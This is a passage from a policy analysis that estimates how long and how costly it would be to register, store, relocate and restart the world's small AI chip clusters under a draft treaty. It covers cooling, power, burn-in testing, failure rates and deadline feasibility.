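All of these figures come from Linesight, which describes the market as tight but stable. Lead times for electrical equipment are longer, at more than 100 weeks for large generators in the Americas.

There is less evidence on CDUs, and it is less consistent. In Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*, the chief executive of the manufacturer LiquidStack said demand was four to five times supply and that some competitors needed a year to deliver. This was early in the boom, and the executive had an interest in making rivals look slow. By mid-2026 a distributor was offering the *RackChiller CDU100 Coolant Distribution Unit*, a 100-kilowatt model, in nine weeks. The GB200 hall above would need 145 of these, so the listing shows only that small orders can arrive before the deadline.

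Governments could avoid much of the wait by choosing halls still under construction and changing the cooling order before the factory fills it. They could also buy chillers and rear-door heat exchangers in advance, since these are useful in almost any data center. They would find it easier to pay for a stockpile they might never need than to get a manufacturer to deliver in 17 weeks.

### Water, climate and altitude

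Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* estimates that a conventional system uses about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year. At that rate, the 1,450-megawatt reference batch would use 3.8 billion gallons (14 million cubic meters) a year, enough for about 34,000 American homes at 300 gallons a day each. Dividing the batch among several sites makes the local demand easier to meet, but a dry region might still refuse to supply the water.

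Dry coolers use almost no water, but they can't make water colder than the outdoor air. With 45°C coolant, that is rarely a problem. NVIDIA says a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year, plus chillers in the hottest weather. H100 servers have a much stricter limit of 30°C, so on a 35°C day a hall of them needs chillers or evaporative cooling, while dry coolers can still handle a hall of Rubin racks.

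Thin air carries less heat, so altitude lowers the H100's temperature limit further. NVIDIA allows intake air of up to 30°C below 1,000 feet (about 300 meters), 25°C from there to 5,000 feet, and 20°C above that. A site in Denver, at 5,280 feet, would therefore have to supply air 10 degrees colder than one near sea level. Cool, low-lying places are best for old hardware, though newer chips could go almost anywhere.

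### Hardware from thousands of owners

AI companies usually fill a hall with one type of rack, and engineers size every pipe and circuit for it. A receiving site under version A would take clusters from thousands of owners. The usual eight-chip servers fit standard 19-inch racks, which would limit the variety, but even a small proportion of other hardware would cause trouble. AMD describes a newer rack standard that is 21 inches wide, and Rahkonen warns that operators have to confirm cold-plate support separately for each type of equipment.

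Machines on the same water loop receive water at the same temperature. If one row of H100s needs water at 20°C, the Rubin racks on that loop also get 20°C water, and the site loses the benefit of warm-water cooling. NVIDIA cites an industry estimate that each degree of increase in water temperature saves about 4% of cooling energy. If that held from 20°C to 41°C, a loop at 20°C would need about 2.4 times as much cooling energy as one at 41°C (1 ÷ 0.96^21). A second loop avoids this but requires more pipes and pumps.

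Separate ownership wastes some space as well. NVIDIA advises against putting unrelated equipment in the same rack as its servers, and owners may want their machines behind their own locked doors. If each rack holds four servers, a cluster of 12 fills three racks, but a cluster of three leaves a quarter of its rack empty. In a hall that holds only two servers per rack, the cluster of three needs two racks and leaves one space unused.

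Standard connections would help in the long run, though they would not make an air-cooled server fit a liquid-cooled hall. Google's *Agile AI architectures* argues for common interfaces so that a building designed for one generation of hardware can serve the next. *Project Deschutes* (Kabbani, 2025) presents a 2-megawatt coolant distribution unit (CDU) that Google designed to work with different AI systems and is sharing with the industry.

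For a program that had to start soon, sorting the hardware by type before it left would be simpler. H100 servers could go to air-cooled sites, including the smaller shared data centers that use an average of only 57% of their power. A 10-megawatt site could house about 6,900 H100s if it were empty, or perhaps 3,000 on the unused 43% of its power. Inspectors would then have more sites to watch, and trucks would have farther to drive. If sorting doubled the two days of driving per load, moving the reference batch in 90 days would take 208 trucks instead of 139. Sorting would still be worthwhile because it would avoid most of the conversions.

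## Storage, reinstallation and keeping services running

Relocated chips can run only in a hall with the right power and cooling, but they can be stored in almost any dry building. Governments could therefore empty the old sites first and store the chips until halls are ready. Warehouse space would cost very little, but owners could not use their chips while they were in storage.

### Storing chips without power

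The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't require declared facilities to be able to run the chips, so a guarded warehouse could qualify if inspectors could monitor it. A program short of electricity could still meet the 120-day deadline this way, but each chip would later need a second move to a working data hall, with another 14 days' notice and another approval.

The floor area for the reference batch follows from the size of NVIDIA's shipping box:

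- One boxed server covers 0.711 × 1.178 meters = 0.84 square meters.
- A single layer of 125,000 boxes covers 105,000 square meters.
- On four levels of shelving, the boxes cover 26,000 square meters.
- If aisles take up half the floor, the warehouse needs 52,000 square meters, or about seven soccer fields.

One large distribution center has that much space. Version A, with 4.4 times as many servers, would need about 230,000 square meters across all the participating countries.

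Running the same servers takes more room, because every 32 servers also need two racks for switches, storage and management. At four servers per rack, the batch fills about 39,000 racks. The table assumes 3 square meters per rack including aisles, a warehouse rent of $100 per square meter a year, and 20 watts per square meter for the warehouse's lighting and climate control.

| Reference batch | In storage | In operation |
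|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 52,000 m² | 117,000 m², plus space for electrical and cooling equipment |
| Power | about 1 MW | 1,740–2,030 MW |
| Cost of the building | $5 million a year in rent | $17.4 billion to build |

The weak power supply also helps with security. A 1-megawatt connection could run at most about 700 of the million H100s, so nobody could secretly switch on the whole stock. Inspectors would still need cameras and seals, because 700 H100s could complete a training run of the size the draft bans in about 17 days.

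Owners could also store servers in their existing racks, shut down and under seal. This would avoid the second truck journey and the warehouse, but inspectors would have to keep watching thousands of separate rooms.

### Storage limits and what degrades

Packed servers tolerate a wide range of conditions:

| Hardware | Temperature | Humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Dell eight-chip server, switched off | −40 to 65°C | 5–95%, with a dew point of at most 27°C |
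| Lenovo GPU server, packed | −20 to 60°C | 8–90% |
| Lenovo GB300 rack, filled with nitrogen | −40 to 70°C | – |
| The same rack with water inside | 5 to 70°C | – |

The figures for the first server come from Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680 Technical Guide*, and those for the rack from Lenovo's *Environmental specifications*. An unheated warehouse would be acceptable in most climates. Lenovo gives a narrower range of 5 to 45°C for a server that is switched off but still in its rack, so an owner who sealed a server in place would have to keep the room at 5°C or above.

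Sudden temperature changes are a bigger risk than steady cold. Dell limits the change to 20°C in an hour and 5°C in 15 minutes. A server that arrives at −20°C therefore needs at least two hours to reach room temperature, and staff should leave it wrapped while it warms so that water doesn't condense on the circuit boards. Lenovo warns that dust and reactive gases can damage the rack, especially when combined with humidity.

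Neither company lists a maximum storage time alongside these limits, but some parts age without power. The batteries that keep a server's clock running go flat, and the capacitors in its power supplies slowly deteriorate. Flash drives gradually lose their data. The industry's endurance standard requires a heavily used enterprise drive to hold its contents for only three months without power at 40°C. The loss matters little if the owner has already copied and erased the drives, although technicians may have to reinstall the operating system. Liquid-cooled racks would need occasional pressure checks in case the nitrogen leaked.

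A few months in storage would probably do the hardware little harm. The main loss is economic, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. If the batch's $30 billion of chips last five years, each year in a warehouse wastes $6 billion of their value, over a thousand times the rent. Dell's standard warranty of one or three years could also run out while a server was in storage.

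### Bringing a server back into service

The restart at the receiving site would go roughly as follows:

1. Staff check the serial number against the custody record, unpack the server and lift it into a rack.
2. They connect power and network cables. Dell's server has eight 400-gigabit network cards, so a batch of such servers would need a million cables just to reach the first switches.
3. Administrators bring the firmware on the main board, accelerators and network cards to matching versions.
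4. They assign network addresses, configure the switches, connect storage and give the owner remote access.
5. Automated tests check each server alone, and then the whole cluster.
6. The owner reloads the data and restarts the work.

If steps 1 to 4 take six technician-hours per server, twice the earlier assumption for removal, the reference batch needs 125,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 94,000 technician-days. Finishing in 100 days with weekends off takes about 1,300 technicians.

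The tests in step 5, called burn-in, run the hardware hard enough to expose faults that a quick check would miss. *Healthy by design* (Akesson and Volta, 2026) describes up to 30 tests that the cloud company Crusoe runs on every server. The tests first check that each component is present, then measure its performance and finally put it under sustained load. One test raises and lowers the load 20 times, because some power faults appear only when demand changes. Another looks for accelerators whose connection to the rest of the server has dropped to a slower speed, often because of a poor physical contact, which transport could easily cause.

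Cluster tests matter because one bad server can slow down all the others. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, a 2024 paper on IBM's AI clusters, describes a training job on 96 servers that suddenly ran almost three times slower because of a faulty power card in one server. AMD's acceptance guide puts tests of each server before tests of the network that connects them.

Burn-in can take from hours to several days, according to Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention*. A schedule from the hardware vendor RDP totals 74 to 124 hours, or three to five days, plus two cold restarts. The servers run near full power for much of this time, so operators can't test them in a hall until its electricity and cooling are ready.

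Restarting most relocated clusters would be easier than starting up a new AI supercomputer. The servers in a 12-server cluster need to work only with each other, and the draft also allows the agency to restrict connections between chips. A receiving site could keep each owner's cluster on a separate network and test the clusters independently.

### Replacing failed parts

Large clusters break down often, even when nobody moves them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day during a training job on about 32,000 chips. Hardware caused 78% of them, most often the chips' memory. At the same rate, the reference batch would have about 290 interruptions a day, 220 of them from hardware.

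The true number could be higher. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. With eight chips per server, that is 6.4 failures per day for every 1,000 servers, or 800 per day for the batch.

Many of these faults need only a restart or the removal of a server from the job. IBM's older figures are a better guide to repairs. About 2% of its servers crashed each month, rising to 5% in the worst month. IBM's staff could replace ordinary memory modules, but the supplier usually had to repair or replace the board that holds the accelerators. At the 2% rate, 2,500 servers in the reference batch would crash each month, in addition to any damaged in transit.

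Dell normally takes back a failed part when it supplies a new one, but the draft treaty would require 14 days' notice before a broken accelerator could leave the site. This could delay repairs to thousands of servers each month. The agency could avoid the delay by giving approved repair shops a standing license and tracking the parts. Owners could also buy Dell's option to keep failed accelerators, but someone would have to store them until an inspector certified their destruction.

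Consolidation makes it easier to keep spares. IBM held about 10% of its servers in reserve. An owner of three or 12 servers can't do this efficiently, but a receiving site with hundreds of similar servers could share a reserve among the owners.

### Turnaround times

The next table breaks down the turnaround time for a small air-cooled cluster. The burn-in times come from RDP's schedule, and the rest are assumptions.

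| Step | Smooth move | Ordinary move |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling and packing | 1 day | 2 days |
| Transport | 2 days | 4 days |
| Unpacking, placing and cabling | 1 day | 4 days |
| Firmware and network | 1 day | 3 days |
| Burn-in | 3 days | 5 days |
| Repairs and retests | 1 day | 5 days |
| Waiting between steps | 1 day | 7 days |
| **Total** | **10 days** | **30 days** |

Recent moves of research clusters are consistent with this range. UC Santa Cruz's *Summer Maintenance 2025* (2025) scheduled seven and a half days to move a cluster within its shared data center and update its software. A Russian mathematics institute planned 25 days for a move to a new server room and said some servers might be offline for up to two weeks longer (INM RAS's *Cluster shutdown on September 5–30, 2025* (2025)). The University at Buffalo expected a much shorter outage for its last two groups of racks,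 which technicians switched off at 7 a.m. and expected to have running again by the end of the next day (University at Buffalo's *Data Center Expansion Schedule* (2025)). All three had a destination ready and administrators who knew the machines, so these moves are better evidence of what a prepared owner can do than of what a rushed program with thousands of owners could do.

Delays often come from the systems around the servers. When the University of North Texas System moved its data center in February 2025, staff moved all the equipment and finished the cabling and routing, but then missed their noon target for restoring services, according to UNT System's *DataBank Migration Communication* (2025). At Harvard, moving just the storage for users' home directories to another floor meant stopping an entire cluster for 44 hours, according to FAS Research Computing's *Boston Data Center Move*.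 AI servers may likewise be unusable until their owner's storage arrives.

At Colossus 1, the final stage took 19 days, from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training, according to Lockwood, citing NVIDIA. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* adds that the start of training was the first functional use, so the 100,000 chips may not all have been running. Even if they were, the rate was about 5,300 a day. Moving the reference batch in 100 days would mean restarting 10,000 a day, nearly twice as many. Several sites could share the work, but they would be handling used machines from thousands of owners instead of identical new racks.

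### How many chips would be idle

The cost to users depends on two numbers:

**chips out of service = chips moved per day × turnaround time in days**

If crews remove the reference batch from its old sites over 100 days, they switch off 10,000 chips a day. With a 30-day turnaround, the first chips return to service on day 30, when 300,000 chips (10,000 × 30) are out of service. The number out of service stays at that level until the last chips are removed on day 100, then falls to zero by day 130.

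The last column of the table values the lost time at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Turnaround | Chips idle at the peak | Total chip-days lost | Value of the lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100,000 | 10 million | $0.5 billion |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 30 million | $1.4 billion |
| 90 days | 900,000 | 90 million | $4.3 billion |

Moving the batch faster increases the number of chips idle at once but not the total computing time lost. If crews finished in 50 days with the same 30-day turnaround, 600,000 chips would be idle at the peak, but each would still lose 30 days. Only a shorter turnaround reduces the total loss, and a rush would probably lengthen the turnaround because servers would arrive faster than technicians could test them.

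Storage has the same effect. If crews clear the small clusters between day 14 and day 120, the average chip leaves on day 67. On the quicker of the earlier estimates for version A, power starts to arrive on day 92 and is all in place by day 150 or 195, so the average chip gets it between day 121 and day 144. It would therefore wait 54 to 77 days, and handling and tests would bring the turnaround close to the 90-day case. A government that wanted the chips out of their old sites as soon as possible would have to accept this loss, but one that was satisfied with inspections in the meantime could leave each cluster running until its place at the receiving site was ready.

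### Moving in waves and lending capacity

An owner can keep part of a service running by moving its servers in batches. Suppose a lab has 12 servers and a 30-day turnaround. If it sends them all together, it has no servers for 30 days. If it sends six, then sends the rest once those are back in service, it has half its capacity for 60 days. The total loss is the same, 360 server-days, but urgent work can continue throughout. Doing this at all 45,000 small clusters would require at least 45,000 extra truck stops, and as many extra visits if inspectors watched every removal.

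The Buffalo move shows that relocating racks in well-planned groups can take very little capacity out of service. The university moved 30 racks in five groups of at most seven between August 11 and November 4, 2025. At two days per rack, the moves kept an average of 0.7 racks out of service over the 85 days (30 × 2 ÷ 85). Staff had already tested the network and installed a second storage system at the new site, according to University at Buffalo's *Data Center Infrastructure Improvement*. Power outages unrelated to the moves still stopped the whole center for several days in August.

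Harvard used a similar method for electrical work in May 2026. Engineers let running jobs finish before idling half of a row of servers, including some with H100s and H200s, so they should not have had to cancel any jobs (FAS Research Computing's *MGHPCC power work* (2026)).

Lending replacement capacity can remove most of the interruption. Before NERSC moved its Edison supercomputer in 2015, it installed the first part of a new machine, Cori, in the new building. It could then switch Edison off "with essentially no disruption to service", according to a former deputy of operations quoted in Berkeley Lab's *NERSC and the HPC Community Bid Farewell to Cori Supercomputer*. On a smaller scale, a University of Pennsylvania lab that helps run the volunteer computing project Folding@home moved shared services to Amazon's cloud while its own hardware was in transit, according to the project's *Server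 move and brief outage*.

The same formula gives the size of the loan. With a 30-day turnaround, the reference batch needs a pool of 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 120,000 modern chips drawing 255 megawatts of IT power. As each owner's servers came back, the next owner could use the pool. For all of version A over 100 days, the pool would be 4.4 million ÷ 100 × 30 = 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of the projected world stock. Hyperscalers could supply this if governments paid them, especially from new chips entering service. With a 10-day turnaround, 0.8% would be enough.

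A loan of computing capacity helps an owner only if its software and data work on the borrowed machines. A lab that needs nine days to upload its files should start before anyone switches off its servers.

### Workloads that are hard to move

University computing largely supports MIRI's view that small owners could manage well enough with remote access. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *High Performance Computing Expansion Completed* describes how the university moved its research computing off campus to a shared center in Holyoke, Massachusetts, that Harvard and MIT also use. The university expected better performance and lower costs. The center shuts down every year for maintenance, so its researchers already put up with some downtime. In 2025 the shutdown ran from a Monday morning to a Friday afternoon, according to Harvard Medical School's *No jobs will run, and sign-in services will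 be unavailable*.

These universities chose to move and had months to prepare. Once the servers are running again, remote access is probably a modest burden for most owners. The interruption is a more serious concern, because a 30-day stop is about seven times as long as the one in Holyoke. Some workloads would also have trouble afterward.

**Hospitals and factories.** Signals take time to travel through optical fiber, so a receiving site 500 kilometers away adds at least 5 milliseconds to every reply. A doctor waiting for a scan result wouldn't notice the delay, but the reply would come too late for a factory robot that adjusts its movements every few milliseconds. A broken connection is the greater danger for a hospital, so it would need a second line and some way to work without the AI system.

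The draft leaves some room for local systems. An owner can keep two H100 servers without coming under the rule, and IBM's service for running finished models typically used eight or fewer chips per model. But a single B200 server is too large, and the draft forbids splitting up a larger cluster to avoid the rule. The draft's possible exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles apply to the size of training runs, so they would not let a hospital keep its servers.

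**Data that must stay in a country.** Most moves would be domestic, so they need not break laws that keep health or financial records within a country. A small country without a suitable receiving site would have more difficulty, but it could build a small one, register the clusters where they are, or change its law. Owners might also object to foreign inspectors near confidential records, although inspectors can count chips without access to the data.

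**Classified work.** A military or intelligence agency can't put its servers in a shared commercial hall. The draft allows sensitive facilities to rely more on automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often, which would work whether the chips are registered where they are or moved to a separate government site. A government could abuse this rule by classifying the building that houses a secret AI project, so other governments would probably accept such exemptions only for a short, fixed list of sites.

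Some research computers process data as a telescope, microscope or particle detector produces it. If the chips move to another site, an instrument that generates 10 gigabytes a second needs an 80-gigabit-per-second connection to them for the raw data alone. Without that connection, the move could put the instrument out of use.

Nobody has counted these workloads. If 10% of the small clusters ran them, governments would have about 4,500 exceptions to monitor. Visiting each one three times a year would mean 13,500 visits, which would take about 150 inspectors. Registering these clusters in place would therefore be feasible if officials checked each claim and other owners could not easily get the same exemption.

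## How long the whole program would take

A small cluster can be running at a new site 10 to 30 days after technicians switch it off at the old one. The whole program would take much longer, because most clusters would have to wait until someone found them or until a suitable hall was ready.

### Which steps can overlap

Most stages of the program can run at the same time, even though each chip goes through them in nearly the same order. Officials have to find a chip before they can give 14 days' notice of moving it, and the new hall needs power and cooling before technicians can test anything there. But crews can empty the first sites while investigators look for the rest. Builders can start on the first day, or even before the treaty takes effect, because they only need to know roughly how many chips are coming and what type they are.

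The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the finish date. A delay in any of these steps delays the whole program, while speeding up other steps does not make it finish sooner. For example, if the halls for version A (moving only clusters under 1,000 H100-equivalents) are ready on day 290, doubling the number of moving crews would only fill the warehouses sooner.

### A simple model

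A cautious estimate lets only the moving and the site preparation overlap:

**total time = time to find + the longer of (chips ÷ daily moving rate) and (time to prepare receiving sites) + time to restart**

The low, middle and high cases use these inputs:

- **Time to find: 14, 100 or 730 days.** In the low case, governments already have a register and only have to check it. The middle case uses MIRI's date for clusters above 100 H100-equivalents and assumes that most smaller owners have reported by then. The high case uses MIRI's date for the smallest clusters.
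- **Moving rate: 50,000, 33,000 or 16,500 chips a day.** The industry may now be installing 49,000 new chips a day. Removing a server takes about half as long as installing one, so the same crews could relocate 49,000 × 6 ÷ 9 = 33,000 a day. The low case adds general movers and owners' staff, and the high case has only half the crews.
- **Time to restart: 7, 24 or 60 days.** The first two figures are the steps after arrival in a smooth and an ordinary move. The third is a guess for rushed crews with damaged hardware.

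Preparation time depends on chip production. All the cases assume that production stops on day 1 and that relocated chips get the halls meant for new ones. Chips already sold fill the halls that open in the first 92 or 184 days. After that, halls for 93 megawatts of servers open each day at the current pace, or 55 megawatts at the slower pace that the International Energy Agency expects. In version A's high case, the servers need 14.5 ÷ 1.14 = 12.7 gigawatts, so the last servers get power on day 184 + 12,700 ÷ 55 = 415.

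In the middle case for versions A and B, cooling equipment arrives later than power. A conversion takes 8 to 11 months, or about 290 days. In the low case, governments avoid this delay because they have already bought the equipment or chosen air-cooled halls.

Version C can use only halls at its 40 campuses, which have 43% of today's capacity. The middle and high cases assume that these campuses also get 43% of the new halls. The low case assumes that builders put all the new halls there.

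The table gives low, middle and high values in days, rounded to the nearest ten. Version B here means version A plus the mid-size sites.

| Version | Moving | Preparing sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 / 130 / 610 | 120 / 290 / 420 | 140 / 410 / 1,400 |
| B | 100 / 250 / 970 | 160 / 290 / 560 | 180 / 410 / 1,760 |
| C | 360 / 610 / 1,580 | 360 / 790 / 1,670 | 380 / 910 / 2,460 |

The high totals are too pessimistic. They combine every bad value, and they assume that nobody moves a server or orders a chiller until the search is over. If builders start on day 1 and crews start on day 14, while the search continues, the dates are:

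| Version | All clusters registered | Old sites empty | All chips working again | What fixes the finish date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | day 14 / 100 / 730 | day 60 / 150 / 740 | day 130 / 310 / 800 | sites / sites / search |
| B | day 14 / 100 / 730 | day 110 / 260 / 980 | day 170 / 310 / 1,040 | sites / sites / crews |
| C | day 14 / 100 / 730 | day 370 / 620 / 1,590 | day 380 / 810 / 1,730 | crews / sites / sites |

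In the middle case, versions A and B take about ten months and version C takes more than two years. A and B finish together because both wait for cooling equipment, and the power for B is also ready by about day 290. The estimate for B is somewhat optimistic, since an order for twice as many chillers would probably take longer to fill. If B also had to clear a fifth of the large-site capacity, crews would need 409 days to move the 13.5 million chips, and the last chips would restart around day 450.

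In version A's middle case, the average chip leaves its old site around day 80. If chips restart at a steady pace between day 116 and day 314, the average one is out of service for 135 days. At $2 per chip-hour, or $48 per day, idling 4.4 million chips for that long costs $28.5 billion. Leaving each cluster running until its new place was ready would reduce the outage to about 30 days and the cost to $6.3 billion. Governments would have to decide whether emptying the small sites five months earlier was worth the extra $22 billion.

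### Version C in units of Colossus 2

The projected installed base of 53 million H100-equivalents would fill 36 campuses the size of Colossus 2 (53 million ÷ 1,475,000). Measured by power, it would fill about 42, because the whole stock needs about 52 gigawatts of IT power and Colossus 2 uses about 1.25 gigawatts if its newest section is as efficient as the rest.

A site in Shackelford County, Texas, suggests how long such a campus might take to build. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, it had no operating capacity in April 2026 and should reach 2 gigawatts, with 4.2 million H100-equivalents, in the last quarter of 2028. That is at least two and a half years, slightly longer than version C's middle case. The 4.2 million figure depends on chips much more efficient than today's. With today's mix of hardware, the site would hold only about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (2 gigawatts ÷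 1.2 ÷ 0.98 kilowatts).

A rival proposal, *Plan A*, would gather computing capacity even more drastically. Published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, it is a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centers if the other broke the deal. Forethought doubts that governments would detect cheating quickly enough or go through with the destruction, but it does not estimate how long the relocation would take.

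Under Plan A, countries would have less need to move old chips, because the world's computing capacity would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and the new chips could go straight to the right place. Countries would also keep as much capacity in "cold storage" as they had before the deal.

A similar approach would work for version C at today's growth rate. If every new chip went to the 40 campuses for a year and total capacity grew 2.6-fold, the campuses' share would rise from 43% to (0.43 + 1.6) ÷ 2.6 = 78% without anyone moving a server. But the campuses would have to take in 85 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as version C moves, and governments could not stop chip production during that year.

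The starting date matters too. In Plan A's scenario, the idea stays politically out of reach until 2028 or 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world would have about 360 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, enough to fill more than 240 campuses the size of Colossus 2.

### Which parts of the 120-day deadline are plausible

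Article V allows 120 days for every covered cluster, although the draft's own appendix gives authorities until year 2 to find the smallest. Some parts of the deadline are much more realistic than others:

- **Monitoring the clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents** is plausible if governments have mapped them in advance. These clusters hold 92% of the capacity, and most could stay where they are.
- **Filing a register** is plausible if owners report honestly. It would have gaps, and if production continued it would miss about one chip in seven by the last day.
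- **Emptying the small sites into storage** is just about possible for clusters that officials find by day 100. Crews who only removed servers could handle about 98,000 chips a day and clear all of version A in 45 days. But the program would also need about 3,000 inspectors.
- **Getting the small clusters running again** is unlikely. Even the low case takes 130 days, and it assumes a small number of chips, a production stop and advance purchases of cooling equipment. Governments would need to have halls ready before the treaty took effect.

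Version B could meet the deadline only by storing most of its chips. Version C could not meet it at all.

A looser reading of Article V would make the deadline easier to meet. The article requires clusters to be in facilities that the government has declared and that inspectors can monitor. A government could declare every server room by day 120 and move the contents later, when the Coalition Technical Body told it to consolidate further. Until then, inspectors would have about 45,000 small sites to monitor. Even under this reading, a country that discovered a cluster in month 18 would have missed the deadline, however cooperative it had been. A final text could avoid this by applying the 120 days only to clusters above 100 H100-equivalents and giving countries two years for the rest.

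An American export rule from January 2025 is a rough guide to how much time regulators consider reasonable for compliance. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and 365 days for certain security requirements. President Trump rescinded it the same year (CNAS 2025). The rule required companies to arrange licenses and security, but they did not have to move hardware out of their server rooms.

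The notes to Article V also mention a staged alternative, in which countries would have 10 days for data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000, with smaller ones to follow. With a Pareto exponent of 0.7, these stages would cover 57% of computing capacity by day 10 and 80% by day 40. Scher and colleagues point out that staging might suit the inspectors' growing capacity but would give states more time to hide chips. It also seems unnecessarily slow for sites that intelligence agencies probably already know about.

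### What early registration would secure

The best argument for MIRI's schedule is that inspectors could begin monitoring most of the world's capacity in the first few days, without moving any chips. About 510 sites hold 80% of that capacity, and they include every cluster that could complete a banned training run within about a day. On this view, it matters little whether the last university cluster reaches a receiving site in month 4 or month 14.

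After day 1, the clusters that inspectors have not yet reached still hold about 10.6 million H100-equivalents, more than half of what the world had at the end of 2025. They hold 4.4 million after day 10 and 1.3 million after day 100. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of that plan, gives a tracking rate of 98.5%. Even at that rate, the untracked 1.5% of today's projected stock would be 800,000 H100-equivalents.

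MIRI's deadlines also leave many clusters enough time to finish a banned run. Each deadline roughly matches the time the smallest cluster in its size range needs for such a run, but larger clusters in the same range need much less. A cluster of 900 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 operations in 13 days, yet authorities have until day 100 to find it. Under the Pareto distribution, about 9,200 of the clusters due to be found by day 100 could complete such a run before then. Nearly all of the 34,400 smaller clusters could also finish one before their deadline in year 2, although the smallest would need almost the whole two years.

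Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit, slightly below the computation used to train some near-frontier models from 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Around 1,800 of the clusters due by day 100 could match that in time. Repeating a 2025 model would not be a disaster in itself, but the same computation produces more capable models as training methods improve, so the gap becomes more serious the later the treaty starts.

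Governments could narrow the gap by ordering every unregistered cluster to stay off until inspectors had counted it. Law-abiding owners would comply, but they are not the ones most likely to attempt a banned run. Investigators would do better to work through the 100-to-1,000 range from the biggest buyers in the sales records down.

Most clusters are hard to combine because no fast network connects them. The greater danger is that someone buys or steals chips from many small sites and installs them together. One percent of the 4.4 million, or 44,000 H100s, could reach the banned threshold in about six hours as a single cluster. But that cluster would need about 64 megawatts of IT power, so a government would have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

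### The bottlenecks, ranked by delay

The next table shows how long each bottleneck would hold up version A if everything else went smoothly.

| Bottleneck | Production continues | Production stops | Chips need not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1–3.6 years, or longer without a grid connection | 5–6.5 months | none |
| Finding the smallest clusters | up to 2 years | up to 2 years | up to 2 years |
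| Cooling | 8–11 months | 8–11 months | none |
| Crews | about 9 months | about 5 months | about 2 months |
| Testing and restart | 1–4 weeks | 1–4 weeks | none |
| Notice and approval | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |

The table leaves out trucks, because version A needs only about 600 of them for three months, too few to hold up the program.

Under ordinary conditions, power is the worst bottleneck. New chips would fill the new halls, and existing sites might have room for only about one reference batch. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* similarly found that "time to power is what matters most" for the return on investment in commercial data centers. The search could take nearly as long as the wait for power, but clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents hold only about 30% of version A's chips, so most of the program could finish without them.

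If the chips need not run, power, cooling and testing no longer matter, and finding the chips becomes the main bottleneck. The United States could shorten the search by keeping better records now. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the Commerce Department keep track of sales of American chips and that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers. But those rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, so they would do little to help locate older hardware in American server rooms.

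**If production stops,** power falls from first place to third, behind the search and cooling. Article VI of the draft would make a stop possible by halting production wherever inspectors cannot yet track the chips and by letting the Executive Council cap annual output. The first kind of stop might be brief. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) estimated that about three factories make nearly all the processors for AI chips, so inspectors could soon be monitoring all of them. Governments would probably need the cap as well if they wanted the halls for relocated chips.

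**Governments with emergency powers** could do more by requisitioning space than by building faster. In a 2025 report on AI infrastructure, the AI developer Anthropic blamed "yearslong delays" on a patchwork of regulatory processes and argued that the executive branch could remove many obstacles without new authority from Congress. But permits are only part of the wait, since large transformers also take years to arrive. China can override local objections more easily than most countries, yet its draft $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centers has a target date of 2028 (James 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*).

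Requisition could work within weeks. Version A would add about 15% to the power demand of the sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The draft bans large training runs and restricts AI research, so some of the chips already at those sites would have less permitted work to do. If operators switched off 15% of the chips there, the small clusters could use the freed electricity, at least where the halls had enough air cooling. Finding the small clusters and cooling them would then be the main bottlenecks. The hosts would be switching off modern chips to run older ones, which makes sense only if small owners cannot rent time on the hosts' machines instead.

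**If owners resist,** the search becomes the longest step, and its length is hard to predict. Scher expects most owners to report their chips because companies usually obey the law. If a tenth of the small owners didn't report theirs, investigators would have to look for about 4,500 clusters with a total of roughly 440,000 H100s. Court cases could also delay the removal of clusters at known locations. Generous buy-backs would reduce both problems.

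Resistance by a government would cause worse delays. The Coalition Technical Body has to approve each transfer of chips, and either the United States or China can veto its decisions, so either could stall the program for everyone. Countries outside the agreement have no deadline. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. For the others, it relies partly on export controls while their existing chips break or become obsolete, which would take years. A member that decides to leave must help neutralize its clusters over 12 months, two months longer than version A takes in the middle case.
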